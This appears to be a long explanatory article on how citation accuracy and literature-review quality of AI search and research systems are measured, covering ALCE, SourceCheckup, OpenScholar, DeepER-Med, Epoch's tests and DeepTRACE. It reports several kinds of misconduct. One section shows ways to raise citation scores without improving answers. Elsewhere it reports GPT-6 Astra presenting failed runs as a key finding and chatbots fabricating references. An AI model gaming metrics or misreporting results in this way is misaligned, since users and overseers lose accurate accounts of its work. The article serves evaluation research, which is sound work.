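A citation counts towards precision if it is relevant and the statement's citations together fully support the statement. Extra citations don't lower precision as long as each would fully support the statement by itself.

Suppose a chatbot writes about the invented migraine drug, "Tavoprine reduces headache days in adults with chronic migraine and is taken once a day." It cites the Brandt and Ivers trial for the effect, the drug's leaflet for the dose, and a history of migraine that mentions neither. The trial and the leaflet support the whole sentence without the history, so the history is irrelevant. Removing either the trial or the leaflet would leave half the sentence without a source, so two of the three citations count and precision is 2/3.

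If the history is replaced with a second trial that found the same effect, the statement is still supported when either trial is removed, so the program labels both trials irrelevant. Precision drops to 1/3, even though the references have improved. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. Liu, Zhang and Liang avoided it by asking people whether each citation gave full, partial or no support. They count a partly supporting citation when the citations together fully support the statement and none of them does so alone. All three citations count under that rule.

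### The first audit and the first benchmark

In February and March 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that write answers with citations. The questions ranged from old Google queries to essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four people recruited online completed a training exercise and then judged the answers. They scored how helpful each answer seemed without seeing its citations, then judged its statements and sources. On a sample of 250 answers that three people rated, pairs of raters agreed at least 82% of the time.

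| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences that needed them (citation recall), and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. YouChat lowered the average recall, which would be 65% without it. Average recall was 63% for factual questions with a short answer and 44% for the All Souls questions, which no single web page answers.

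Raters found YouChat's answers the most helpful and Bing Chat's the least, the reverse of their order on precision. The correlation between helpfulness and precision was −0.96, but four systems are weak evidence of a general rule. The ratings do show that raters who could not see the citations did not notice when an answer was poorly sourced.

An audit like this is slow to repeat, since each answer with citations took a rater about four minutes. Gao and colleagues therefore built ALCE, a benchmark, or fixed set of questions and scoring rules for comparing systems. It has 3,000 questions from three existing collections, and a system must cite 100-word passages from Wikipedia or a large copy of the web. ALCE's automated judge, TRUE, is a language model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. According to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of work on citation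 by language models, nine later studies reused ALCE as a benchmark.

When Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT the five best-matching passages for each question, its citation recall was 74% on ambiguous factual questions and 51% on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". GPT-4 did no better with the same number of passages. TRUE's labels matched human raters' judgements fairly well on recall (a kappa of 0.70) and less well on precision (0.53). The raters agreed with only 66% of its "irrelevant" labels, and Gao and colleagues attribute the false alarms to its inability to recognise partial support.

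In another test, ChatGPT answered from memory, and a program then attached the closest passage to each sentence. On the Reddit questions, these answers contained 18.6% of the key points in the reference answers, compared with 12.0% for answers based on passages. But their citation recall was only 15.5%, compared with 51.1%. ChatGPT often wrote correct statements that did not match any of the passages.

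### Raising the score without improving the answer

The simplest way to raise a citation score is to remove unsupported statements. In the worked example above, suppose the three useless citations belong to the three unsupported statements. Deleting those statements and their citations would raise recall, precision and F1 to 1. The answer would be 30% shorter and might omit the point the user asked about. Deleting the statements would improve the answer if they were wrong, but the scores would rise just as much if they were correct.

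A system can also get high citation scores by copying its sources. Gao and colleagues tested this by returning the top search result as the answer and citing that same result. Citation recall and precision were both 99.4%, although the text read much less like a human answer. Returning only the first two sentences of the passage scored 98.7% and read well, but the share of correct short answers it contained fell to 18.9%, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. Gao and colleagues score fluency and correctness alongside citations so that neither kind of copying comes out best overall.

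Commercial systems were already doing something similar in 2023. When Bing Chat was asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it closely paraphrased web pages about biological evolution. Its citations supported what it wrote, but it didn't answer the question. Across the four systems, citation precision was higher when sentences more closely resembled their sources. Liu, Zhang and Liang suggest that this copying explains why the system with the best precision seemed the least helpful.

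Developers can also use the judge to select answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On the factual questions, the improvement was 8.6 percentage points when measured by TRUE but only 4.6 when measured by human raters. On the Reddit questions, it was 10.2 and 8.9. The answers did improve, but a score is likely to exaggerate the improvement when developers have also used it to choose the answers.

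### SourceCheckup

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested on a much larger scale whether sources support medical answers. Its automated system, SourceCheckup, evaluated seven models on 800 medical questions and checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and some sources contradicted the answer. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

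*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version with 1,200 questions and five models, describes the method in detail. The researchers collected 400 web pages from each of three sources: the Mayo Clinic's patient pages, the doctors' reference work UpToDate, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page. Each model then answered in two or three sentences with links to its sources.

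GPT-4 next split the answers into statements that each contained a single fact. For example, a sentence that gave one percentage for men and another for women became two statements. GPT-4 then compared each statement with the text of every source in the same answer, which came to more than 40,000 pairs. A statement passed if at least one source confirmed it.

This measure is more lenient than citation recall because a source counts even if the chatbot attached it to another sentence, but stricter because two sources that each confirm half of a statement cannot be combined to support it.

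**Agreement with doctors.** Three doctors judged 284 of the same statement-source pairs as GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with them individually 85%, 88% and 81% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (85% on average). It matched their majority verdict 88% of the time, but a majority verdict is steadier than any one doctor's. GPT-4 had also written the answers in this sample, so a further check used 100 pairs from Claude 2.1 and found 89% agreement. Doctors also reviewed 110 statements by GPT-4 with web search that GPT-4 as judge had called unsupported, and agreed with 105 of those verdicts. Because this review covered only statements called unsupported, it could not reveal any that the judge had wrongly accepted.

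The doctors' task was apparently to score whether GPT-4's decision was correct, and the decision may have swayed them if they saw it first. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of human raters on a three-level scale. The verdicts matched 56% of the time when the raters worked from scratch. On a different set of topics, where the raters saw GPT-4o's verdict first, they matched 72% of the time.

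The 2024 version gives these results for the five models:

| Model | Links that load | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Almost all the links given by GPT-4 with web search worked, but 31% of its statements lacked support, which a check for dead links would miss. Only 4% of the working links supported no statement in the answer. The main problem was that GPT-4 wrote more than its sources covered, averaging six statements and fewer than two sources per answer. Wu and colleagues suggest that it may have added material from its training to what it had found.

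Part of the shortfall arose because GPT-4 with web search gave no source in over 20% of its answers, despite being asked for links, and every statement in those answers counts as unsupported. If those answers were about as long as the others, roughly 87% of statements and 68% of whole answers were fully supported among the answers that did give sources. The published figures better describe the product as a whole, so these estimates are a better guide to what readers can expect when an answer includes references.

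When GPT-4 searched the web, its sources fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions, but only about 30% of its answers to the Reddit questions. The Reddit questions are more open-ended and often need several sources. The Mayo Clinic questions may also have been unusually easy, because GPT-4 had written each one from a page that a search could find, and it cited the Mayo Clinic more than any other site when it searched. Liu, Zhang and Liang had reduced this problem for some of their questions by submitting new Reddit posts before search engines could index them. The 30% figure is probably closer to what patients would get when they describe their own symptoms.

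### Partial support

A source partially supports a statement if it supports some of the information in it but not all. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (2024) gives the example of a sentence that says Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia and lies in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania. The cited passage confirms the humidity but not the location. Citation recall counts this sentence as a failure, just as it would if the source were about something else entirely, so the measure arguably makes the answers look worse than they are.

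Thakur and colleagues give half credit for partial support. They evaluated 45 systems that researchers had entered in TREC, a yearly contest in information retrieval. If an answer has three sentences, one with partial support, one with full support and one with no citation, its total credit is 1.5. Weighted precision divides this by the two citations, giving 0.75, and weighted recall divides it by the three sentences, giving 0.50.

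How partial support is counted makes a large difference to the score. Of the 6,742 judgments that human raters made from scratch, 2,752 were full support and 1,652 were partial. The score is 41% if only full support counts, 53% if partial support gets half credit, and 65% if it gets full credit. GPT-4o's verdicts on the same pairs give 46%, 64% and 82%, because it chose "partial" more often than the human raters and "no support" about half as often. Any score that gives credit for partial support therefore depends heavily on who applies the label.

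*Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation* found that partial support was difficult to detect with even the best automatic measures, and *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (2024) found that no single measure was consistently best. Some researchers reduce the resulting errors by using the category only where they need it. *MedCite* (2025), a study of medical citations, gives its automated judge two options for recall (fully supported or not) and three for precision. *RefVerifier* (2026), which describes a tool for checking references in manuscripts, reports results under both a lenient and a strict reading of "partially supported".

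Splitting sentences into single facts, as SourceCheckup does, removes much of the problem. The Macquarie Island sentence would become one supported statement and one unsupported one, so a reader could see which part lacks a source. Giving the whole sentence half credit doesn't show this. A claim that tavoprine helps "adults and children" would earn half a point from the trial in adults, even though the unsupported half could lead a parent to give a child a drug untested in children.

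### Abstracts, full text and paywalls

SourceCheckup reads whole web pages, but many tests on scientific papers give the judge only the abstract. An abstract leaves out most of a paper's methods and results, so the judge may reject a claim whose evidence appears elsewhere in the paper, or miss a contradiction there. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) reports that missing evidence also affects search. When the abstract of a cited paper lacked the evidence for a claim, adding passages from the full text improved that paper's position in the search results 47% of the time and worsened it 8% of the time.

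*DeepSciVerify* (Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first judges a claim on the abstract, and looks for the full text only if the abstract neither supports nor contradicts the claim. The system settled 67% of cases on the abstract alone. It scored 4.5 points higher than the best system that read only abstracts, a difference of about four claims in a test set of 91. The 67% figure may overstate how often an abstract is enough, because the creators of the test set had paired each claim with an abstract as its evidence.

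The system checks the abstract first and stops if it seems to support the claim, so it misses cases where the full paper qualifies or contradicts the claim. Models also differ in how readily they accept an abstract as enough evidence. When the correct verdict was "not enough information", Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the claim supported 34% of the time. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake, answering "not enough information" for 33% of the claims that the abstract did support.

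Reading every paper in full would take more time and computation, and might not help with every task. *Affinage* (2026) describes a system that summarises what papers report about each human gene. The system extracted 16% more findings from full text than from abstracts, but the first stage used about 15 times as much computation, and an automated judge rated the resulting summaries about equal. Reading only the abstract is riskier when the task is to check whether a paper reports a specific number, rather than to summarise its findings.

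The full text is often unavailable. *Affinage* retrieved it for about 46% of the papers sought, *RefVerifier* for 58% of references, and Sadeghi and colleagues for 81% of papers. In the 2024 version of SourceCheckup, the problem was small because the models mostly cited free health websites. Only 3% to 7% of working links led to paywalled sites, too few to explain the unsupported statements.

Every way of handling papers that a checker cannot open affects the result. Liu, Zhang and Liang gave raters a separate option for sources behind a paywall or a dead link. Sun and Peng judged every citation on its abstract, to hold paywalled and free papers to the same standard, but they accept that this can pass a claim that only the full text contradicts. If a study leaves out inaccessible papers, its result describes only the accessible ones. Suppose a checker can open 58% of the cited papers and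 finds that 80% of those support their claims. The true figure for all the cited papers could be anywhere from 46%, if none of the others support their claims, to 88%, if all of them do. A study that reports the 80% without the 58% omits most of this uncertainty.

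## Systems that search the literature, compared with experts, 2024 to 2026

A citation score measures the statements in an answer separately. It doesn't measure whether the answer chooses the right papers, covers the main lines of research or puts them in a sensible order, all of which a scientist wants from a literature review. To measure these qualities, researchers asked specialists to read and compare whole answers.

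The best-known comparison is Asai and colleagues' evaluation of OpenScholar, posted as a preprint in late 2024 and published in Nature in February 2026. Specialists preferred OpenScholar's answers to those written by other specialists at least half the time, and Asai and colleagues report that its citations were as accurate as the experts'. Both findings mean less than they appear to.

### From 45 million papers to ten passages

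OpenScholar's 45 million papers yield about 234 million passages. A quick but rough vector search first finds between about a hundred and a thousand candidate passages. A second model, called a reranker, then reads the question together with each candidate, one at a time. This is more accurate but slower, so the system uses it only on the candidates. For a question that draws on several papers, the language model starts from ten passages selected this way.

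Asai and colleagues removed one component at a time to see how much each contributed. The reranker mattered most. When GPT-4o wrote the answers, removing the reranker lowered citation F1 (which combines citation recall and precision, here out of 100) from 39.5 to 22.9. The score fell to 31.0 without the step in which the model criticises and revises its own draft, and to 30.6 without the final citation check.

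Self-criticism does not always help. Asai and colleagues also trained a small model, OpenScholar-8B, from an openly available Llama model with eight billion parameters. Its citation F1 was slightly higher without the self-criticism step (50.2) than with it (47.9). To make its training data, they had a larger Llama model answer generated questions through the whole OpenScholar process, and kept only the answers it rated highly. In about 20% of cases, the larger model judged the first draft better than the final revision, because the revision had changed too much or become repetitive.

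### ScholarQABench

To test OpenScholar, Asai and colleagues built a benchmark called ScholarQABench, with 2,967 questions written by experts. Its largest part, 2,759 questions in biomedicine and neuroscience, has no reference answers, because experts' time was too expensive. A grader can check the citations in a reply to one of these questions but has nothing to compare its content with. The published abstract mentions 208 long answers, and these appear to combine two smaller sets:

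- 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine have a full answer with citations. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote these answers, using ordinary search engines but no AI tools, and timed themselves with a stopwatch. They took 56 minutes on average.
- 100 questions in computer science have a rubric, a list of the points that a good answer must contain. One rubric item, for example, asks the answer to define two types of model near the beginning and explain how they differ.

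The rubric writers spent about 40 minutes searching the literature and listing points. They then read answers to the same question from four AI systems, including GPT-4o and Perplexity Pro, and could revise their list. This may have helped them catch points they had overlooked, but it also gave the systems being tested some influence over the rubric.

An automated judge grades each answer against the rubric. The listed points are worth 60% of the "correctness" score, and an essential point counts twice as much as an optional one. The other 40% depends on general qualities: length, expertise, citations and excerpts from sources. Suppose a rubric has three essential points and two optional ones, so the weights add up to eight. An answer with two of the essential points and both optional ones earns 6/8 of the 60 marks, or 45. If it has good references and excerpts, it might earn the other 40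 and score 85. If an answer with the same scientific content has neither and loses half of the general marks, it scores 65.

The correctness score on this benchmark therefore partly measures citation. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that systems without citations or excerpts tend to score poorly even when they do well on the other criteria. They also found that rubric writers often asked for background and elaboration that the question did not strictly need. A developer could raise a system's score by prompting it for more background, which language models supply easily.

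The scores also depend on who writes the rubric. For ten of the questions, two experts each wrote a rubric independently. Scores for the same answers under the two rubrics had a correlation of 0.79, or 0.60 when only the listed points counted.

### Scores with and without retrieval

These are the results on the 100 computer science questions:

| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 45.0 | 0.1 |
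| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| PaperQA2 | 45.6 | 48.0 |
| Perplexity Pro | 40.0 | not measured |

Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release on the published paper, reports that OpenScholar leads GPT-4o in correctness by 6.1% and PaperQA2, an earlier literature agent, by 5.5%. These figures are the differences in points between OpenScholar-8B's score and theirs in the table.

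Retrieval had a much larger effect on the references than on the rest of the answer. Without retrieval, GPT-4o invented most of its references, while Asai and colleagues found no invented papers in OpenScholar-8B's answers. Most of the real papers GPT-4o named did not support its statements either, at least according to their abstracts, so its citation F1 was almost zero. Yet its correctness score was only about six points below OpenScholar-8B's. Since that score penalises missing sources, the gap in scientific content alone may be smaller. A reader who judged GPT-4o's answers by their content could easily have assumed the references were sound too.

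Giving GPT-4o the ten best passages raised its correctness by 7.4 points. The rest of OpenScholar's process added another 5.3, so more than half of the improvement came from ordinary retrieval, which many other products now have.

### The comparison with expert answers

For the human comparison, 16 scientists judged answers to the 108 questions that had a full expert answer. Raters saw the question, the expert's answer and one system's answer. They scored both answers for organisation, coverage, relevance and usefulness, then chose one or declared a tie. One to three raters judged each pair. Twelve of the 16 scientists had also written answers for the project, but none judged responses to their own questions.

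The raters' comments refer to the answers as A and B, which suggests that they weren't told which one came from OpenScholar. Many could probably have guessed anyway, because OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the experts' and most of the raters had written expert answers themselves.

| Who wrote the answer | Words | Citations | Citation precision | Citation recall | Preferred to the expert's | Expert's preferred |
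|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 290 | 6.0 | 44.4 | 41.5 | – | – |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 716 | 9.8 | 38.0 | 37.1 | 70% | 23% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 579 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 43.2 | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4o from memory | 281 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 32% | 54% |
| PaperQA2 | 167 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 42.2 | not tested | not tested |

OpenScholar-8B's answer won 51% of the comparisons, the expert's answer won 37%, and the rest were ties. The 51% is therefore a better result than a near-even split would be. But with 108 questions, chance alone could move it by about nine points in either direction.

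GPT-4o's 32% is a poor guide to what a chatbot could do, because GPT-4o had no search. Asai and colleagues did not include GPT-4o with ordinary retrieval in the human comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 32% and 70% comes from OpenScholar's design. The baseline is also dated. Price (2026), in *Journal Article*, quotes a Nature news report that AI companies have since added deep research tools to their commercial models, which has greatly improved their accuracy. According to the same report, OpenScholar's main advantage over GPT-5 with deep research is now its much lower cost.

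The experts were also at a disadvantage, because they had about an hour, wrote fewer than 300 words on average, and could not use the AI tools that many researchers now use to find papers. Researchers writing a review for publication read for weeks or months. The comparison shows that scientists often prefer OpenScholar's answer to one that a colleague wrote in about an hour, which is useful to know for someone who would otherwise ask a colleague for a quick summary.

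### Parity with experts on citations

The press release describes OpenScholar's citation accuracy as similar to human experts', without giving either score. The experts' precision of 44.4 and recall of 41.5 give a citation F1 of 42.9. OpenScholar-8B scored 42.8 on the same questions, so the description is correct for that model. OpenScholar-GPT-4o, whose answers the raters liked best, scored 37.5, about five points below the experts.

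The experts' recall of 41.5 is probably low in large part because of how it was measured. Taken literally, it means that their citations fully supported fewer than half of their sentences. That is hard to believe, because the experts had pasted in the paragraph that they thought supported each citation, and Baethge and Jergas estimated a far lower error rate for published medical papers. One expert, asked how to cool the motion of tiny particles levitated by light, named feedback cooling and cited a paper, explained in the next sentence how the method works, and then cited the paper again for the temperature it reached. A human reader would take both citations to cover the explanation, but the automatic measure checks each sentence separately and counts the explanation against recall. Asai and colleagues recognise that this makes their scores too strict.

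A measure this strict also narrows the gap in scores between good and bad citation. Suppose the judge accepts half of the sentences that have proper support and a tenth of those that don't. A writer who properly supports 90% of their sentences would then score 46, and one who supports 70% would score 38, so a real gap of 20 points would appear as 8. Equal scores of 43 are therefore weak evidence that OpenScholar-8B and the experts are equally accurate, and they don't show how accurate either is. Settling both questions would require checking a sample of both sets of answers by hand against the full papers.

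OpenScholar-8B's highest citation F1 on any set of questions that draw on several papers was 56.8, in neuroscience. If the true rate of support is much higher than that, the benchmark can't show it, and "on par with experts" does not mean that users can skip checking the sources.

### Why raters preferred OpenScholar

People often mistake a longer answer for a better one, so Asai and colleagues tested whether length explained why raters preferred OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers to those of experts. They had GPT-4o shorten 50 of the system's answers to an average of 333 words. Raters preferred the shortened answers or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full answers, so length alone does not explain the preference.

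Coverage explains more of the raters' preferences than citations do. Asai and colleagues read 59 of the raters' explanations, of which 29% gave coverage as a key reason, 23% relevance and 12% organisation. Citations, which included whether the system had chosen the important papers, were mentioned in 9%. OpenScholar-GPT-4o outscored the experts on coverage by 0.9 points out of 5 and matched them on relevance.

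The raters also spent only about five minutes on each pair, hardly enough to read both answers closely and open a few of the sources. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have judged the overall quality of the writing and paid less attention to factual correctness and citation accuracy. In the example about levitated particles, the rater preferred OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answer because it was more detailed, but complained that it cited theoretical papers when introducing experimental techniques and missed some of the most representative work. A rater can therefore prefer the answer with the worse references even after noticing the problem.

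Expert answers to the same 108 questions got very different usefulness scores in two comparisons. Raters called 80% of OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers useful, 22.5 points more than the expert answers, which puts the experts at 57.5%. For GPT-4o answering from memory, the figure was 69.7%, 13.9 points below the experts, which puts the experts at about 84%. Different raters may account for some of the difference, but a good short answer probably also looks incomplete next to a long one that covers more. A rating of expert answers in one comparison therefore isn't directly comparable with a rating from another, even when both use the same five-point scale.

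Programs cannot yet replace these raters. Asai and colleagues had an automated judge score the same answers for organisation, coverage and relevance, and its correlation with the human scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.34. On average, it ranked the systems in the same order as the human raters did, so it might still be useful for rough comparisons.

### PaperQA2 and the later benchmarks

PaperQA2 shows how an answer can have better citations and still score badly. Skarlinski and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* describes PaperQA2's forerunner, PaperQA, as an agent that searches for papers, gathers evidence from them and answers the question, repeating the first two steps if it has not found enough evidence. Its developers tested it on LitQA, a set of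 50 multiple-choice questions about scientific papers.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but they don't test whether a system can write a review or cite its sources. When Asai and colleagues ran PaperQA2 on questions that needed a written answer, it had higher citation precision than the experts and every other system in their comparison. But its answers averaged 167 words and about three citations, and it scored much lower than OpenScholar on correctness. It also cost $0.30 to $2.30 per question, compared with about $0.05 for OpenScholar-GPT-4o and less than a cent for OpenScholar-8B.

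PaperQA2 might have done better if its developers had run it. Asai and colleagues had to supply the papers themselves and couldn't access paywalled ones, some of which the original system could use. They were also testing a rival to their own system. Still, the result illustrates a choice every developer faces between precision and coverage. A cautious system that states only what a few sources clearly support will score well on precision, but readers who value coverage will probably like it less.

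Ai2, the non-profit research institute that built OpenScholar with the University of Washington, has since developed the benchmark's computer science questions into a set called ScholarQA-CS2, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). The set is now part of AstaBench, a larger collection of tests for scientific AI agents. OpenScholar itself led to the tool that writes reports in Asta, Ai2's set of research assistants, and to DR Tulu, which searches over several steps. SciArena instead collects preferences on a larger scale, through a website where researchers vote between two models' answers to a question about the literature. More votes reduce the effect of chance, but voters may still not check the references, so a high ranking is mainly evidence that researchers like a model's answers.

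### DeepER-Med

By 2026, a fair comparison had to include other systems that could search. In *DeepER-Med*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared their medical research agent with three commercial products: OpenAI's Deep Research, Google's AI Mode with Deep Search, and OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors. DeepER-Med breaks a question into smaller ones, searches databases of papers and clinical trials for each, and screens the results for relevance, strength of evidence and quality of method. It takes its references directly from the databases.

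Eleven biomedical experts contributed 100 questions from their research areas, such as melanoma and age-related eye disease, and graded the answers. The researchers put every answer into the same format, with a short reply, a report and a reference list, and concealed which system had produced it. The experts assessed accuracy, analysis, references, novelty and comprehensiveness separately. This design addresses several weaknesses of the OpenScholar study. All four systems could search, the common format made it harder to identify a system by its layout, and raters had to consider accuracy even when an answer was well organised.

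| Out of 100 questions | DeepER-Med | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Highly accurate answer | 77 | 69 |
| Relevant references | 81 | 59 |
| Good analysis | 67 | 47 |
| Chosen as best, alone or jointly | 60 | 43 |

DeepER-Med's lead was larger for references and analysis than for accuracy. With 100 questions, its lead of eight in accuracy could well be due to chance, but its lead of 22 in references is unlikely to be. The experts rated DeepER-Med's answer best or joint best on 17 more questions than the strongest rival's. In 27 cases they preferred it because it pointed out connections they had not recognised. These connections may be valuable, but raters are least able to judge such claims from memory.

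The experts commented that some of the commercial products' answers contained fabricated references, so the problem persisted in products with search. Wang and colleagues don't report in their main results how often this happened.

Wang and colleagues were evaluating their own system, which limits the test. They included no human-written answers, so the test compared the products only with one another, not with a specialist. The best product gave a highly accurate answer to only 77 of the 100 questions. The researchers also tried DeepER-Med on eight real cancer cases, and clinicians found that its conclusions agreed with the clinical recommendations in seven. Eight cases are too few to estimate how often it would disagree in practice.

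Reusing the questions may also give an advantage to new systems that resemble DeepER-Med. Wang and colleagues combined the best responses from the four systems into reference answers, which people and a language model, GPT-5.2-pro, then checked and corrected. Asai and colleagues had avoided using model-written reference answers because they can favour other models from the same family.

### Grading against an employer's standard

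A rater can prefer one of two answers even when both are unfit for use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, instead asked whether a model's work would be acceptable from one of its own employees. Its test covers far more than literature questions. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

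In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each task has a rubric of the points on which Epoch would assess an employee, and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues count this as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. They also warn that the models may have earned their points on the easier items, so 65% does not mean that a model is about two-thirds of the way to doing the job.

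One error shows why a specialist has to read the work. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Checking the references would not have caught this, and a reader without experience of such experiments might have taken the result as a real finding.

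Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be careful about letting a model choose between its own answer and an expert's.

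These scores depend on what one organisation expects of its staff, and real employees may not always reach 100% either. But the scores show whether work meets a fixed standard, which a preference between two answers does not. Raters preferred OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answer to an expert's 70% of the time, but nobody asked them whether either answer was good enough to rely on. Researchers testing literature reviews could also ask raters, for example, whether they would include the answer in a grant application after checking it, and how long the corrections would take.

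## Audits of research agents, 2025 to 2026

Research agents write much longer answers than the systems in the previous section. In one audit, reports from GPT-5's deep research mode averaged 142 statements, too many for specialists to check by hand across hundreds of questions. Researchers therefore used automated judges to compare each statement with the pages the report listed. Across the audits, a citation usually led to a page on the right topic, but the page often did not support the statement. Estimates of how often pages failed to support statements vary between audits, and some of the most striking figures are doubtful.

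### DeepTRACE

*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2026) used browser scripts to audit commercial products as an ordinary user sees them. Its results date from 27 August 2025. Of its 303 questions, 168 are debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of contentious issues. An example is "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The other 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine, who had taken part in an earlier study of these products. The paper bases eight measures on the faults those experts complained about.

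GPT-5 first splits each answer into statements and labels each one as relevant to the question or as filler. A program then fetches the full text of every source the answer lists. About 15% of the addresses fail because of paywalls or missing pages, and the audit leaves those sources out. The audit then builds two matrices for each answer, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The citation matrix records which sources each statement cites. The support matrix records which sources support it, whether or not the statement cites them. GPT-5 made about 80,000 judgements to fill in the support matrices.

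The two matrices for an invented answer with four statements and three sources can be combined like this:

| | Source A | Source B | Source C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | cited, supports | cited, supports | – |
| Statement 2 | cited, no support | – | supports, not cited |
| Statement 3 | – | – | cited, no support |
| Statement 4 | – | supports, not cited | supports, not cited |

The main measures are:

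citation accuracy = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

citation thoroughness = citations whose source supports the statement / all cases of support

unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed source supports / relevant statements

The example has four citations, two of them accurate, so citation accuracy is 2/4, or 50%. Two of the five cases of support are cited, so thoroughness is 2/5, or 40%. If all four statements are relevant, the share of unsupported statements is 1/4, or 25%, because only statement 3 lacks support.

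Citation accuracy is close to citation precision, but thoroughness differs from citation recall, which would be 25% in this example because only statement 1 cites a source that supports it. Thoroughness also falls when a writer cites only one of three sources that support a statement, which most readers would not consider a fault. The count of unsupported statements is lenient in the same way as SourceCheckup, because it leaves out statement 2 even though that statement cites the wrong source.

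Three further measures are the share of statements that are relevant, the share of listed sources that the answer never cites, and the share of sources needed to cover the answer's supported statements. The last two measures, one-sidedness and overconfidence, apply only to debate questions. An answer is one-sided unless it contains at least one statement on each side of the debate. A one-sided answer is also overconfident if GPT-5 rates its language at the top of a five-point confidence scale.

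| Product | Sources listed | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements | One-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep research modes* | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 18 | 79% | 13% | 55% |
| YouChat | 57 | 72% | 75% | 63% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 4 | 62% | 90% | 95% |
| Perplexity | 8 | 58% | 98% | 63% |
| Gemini | 33 | 50% | 54% | 80% |
| YouChat ARI | 199 | 39% | 63% | 0% |
| *Ordinary search modes* | | | | |
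| You.com | 4 | 68% | 31% | 52% |
| Bing Chat | 4 | 66% | 23% | 49% |
| Perplexity | 3 | 49% | 32% | 83% |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 40% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 14 | 31% | 59% | 70% |

Venkit and colleagues summarise the citation accuracy of the deep research modes as 40% to 80%. That range is roughly right, although they give Gemini's figure as 50.3% and 40.3% in different places. Deep research greatly improved GPT-5's citation accuracy, but Copilot, Perplexity and YouChat's standard deep research mode scored within ten points of the same companies' ordinary search. YouChat's ARI mode listed 199 sources per report but had the lowest citation accuracy of the deep research modes, 29 points below You.com's ordinary search.

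The automated judge's errors limit what these figures can show. Human annotators repeated 100 of the support judgements, and their labels had a correlation of 0.62 with the judge's. If half of those pairs were supported and the judge erred equally often in both directions, the two agreed on about 81% of pairs. A product whose citations were all sound would then score about 81%. GPT-5, at 79%, might therefore have made few real errors, while the products near 40% would still have made many.

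The figures for unsupported statements are less trustworthy. Relevance is a share of all statements, and lack of support is a share of the relevant ones, so there is no reason for the two percentages to add up to 100. But they add up to exactly 100 for both GPT-5 modes and for YouChat ARI, which suggests that one figure was derived from the other. Perplexity's 98% also conflicts with its citation accuracy. Its deep research reports averaged 30 statements, about seven of them relevant. If 97.5% of those seven lacked support, only one report in six would contain a supported relevant statement, on average. But each report had about six citations, and 58% of them were accurate, which by definition means that the source supported the statement. Both figures could be right only if most of the accurate citations were attached to filler, and GPT-5 was instructed that sentences with citations are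 almost never filler. Copilot's 90% has the same problem.

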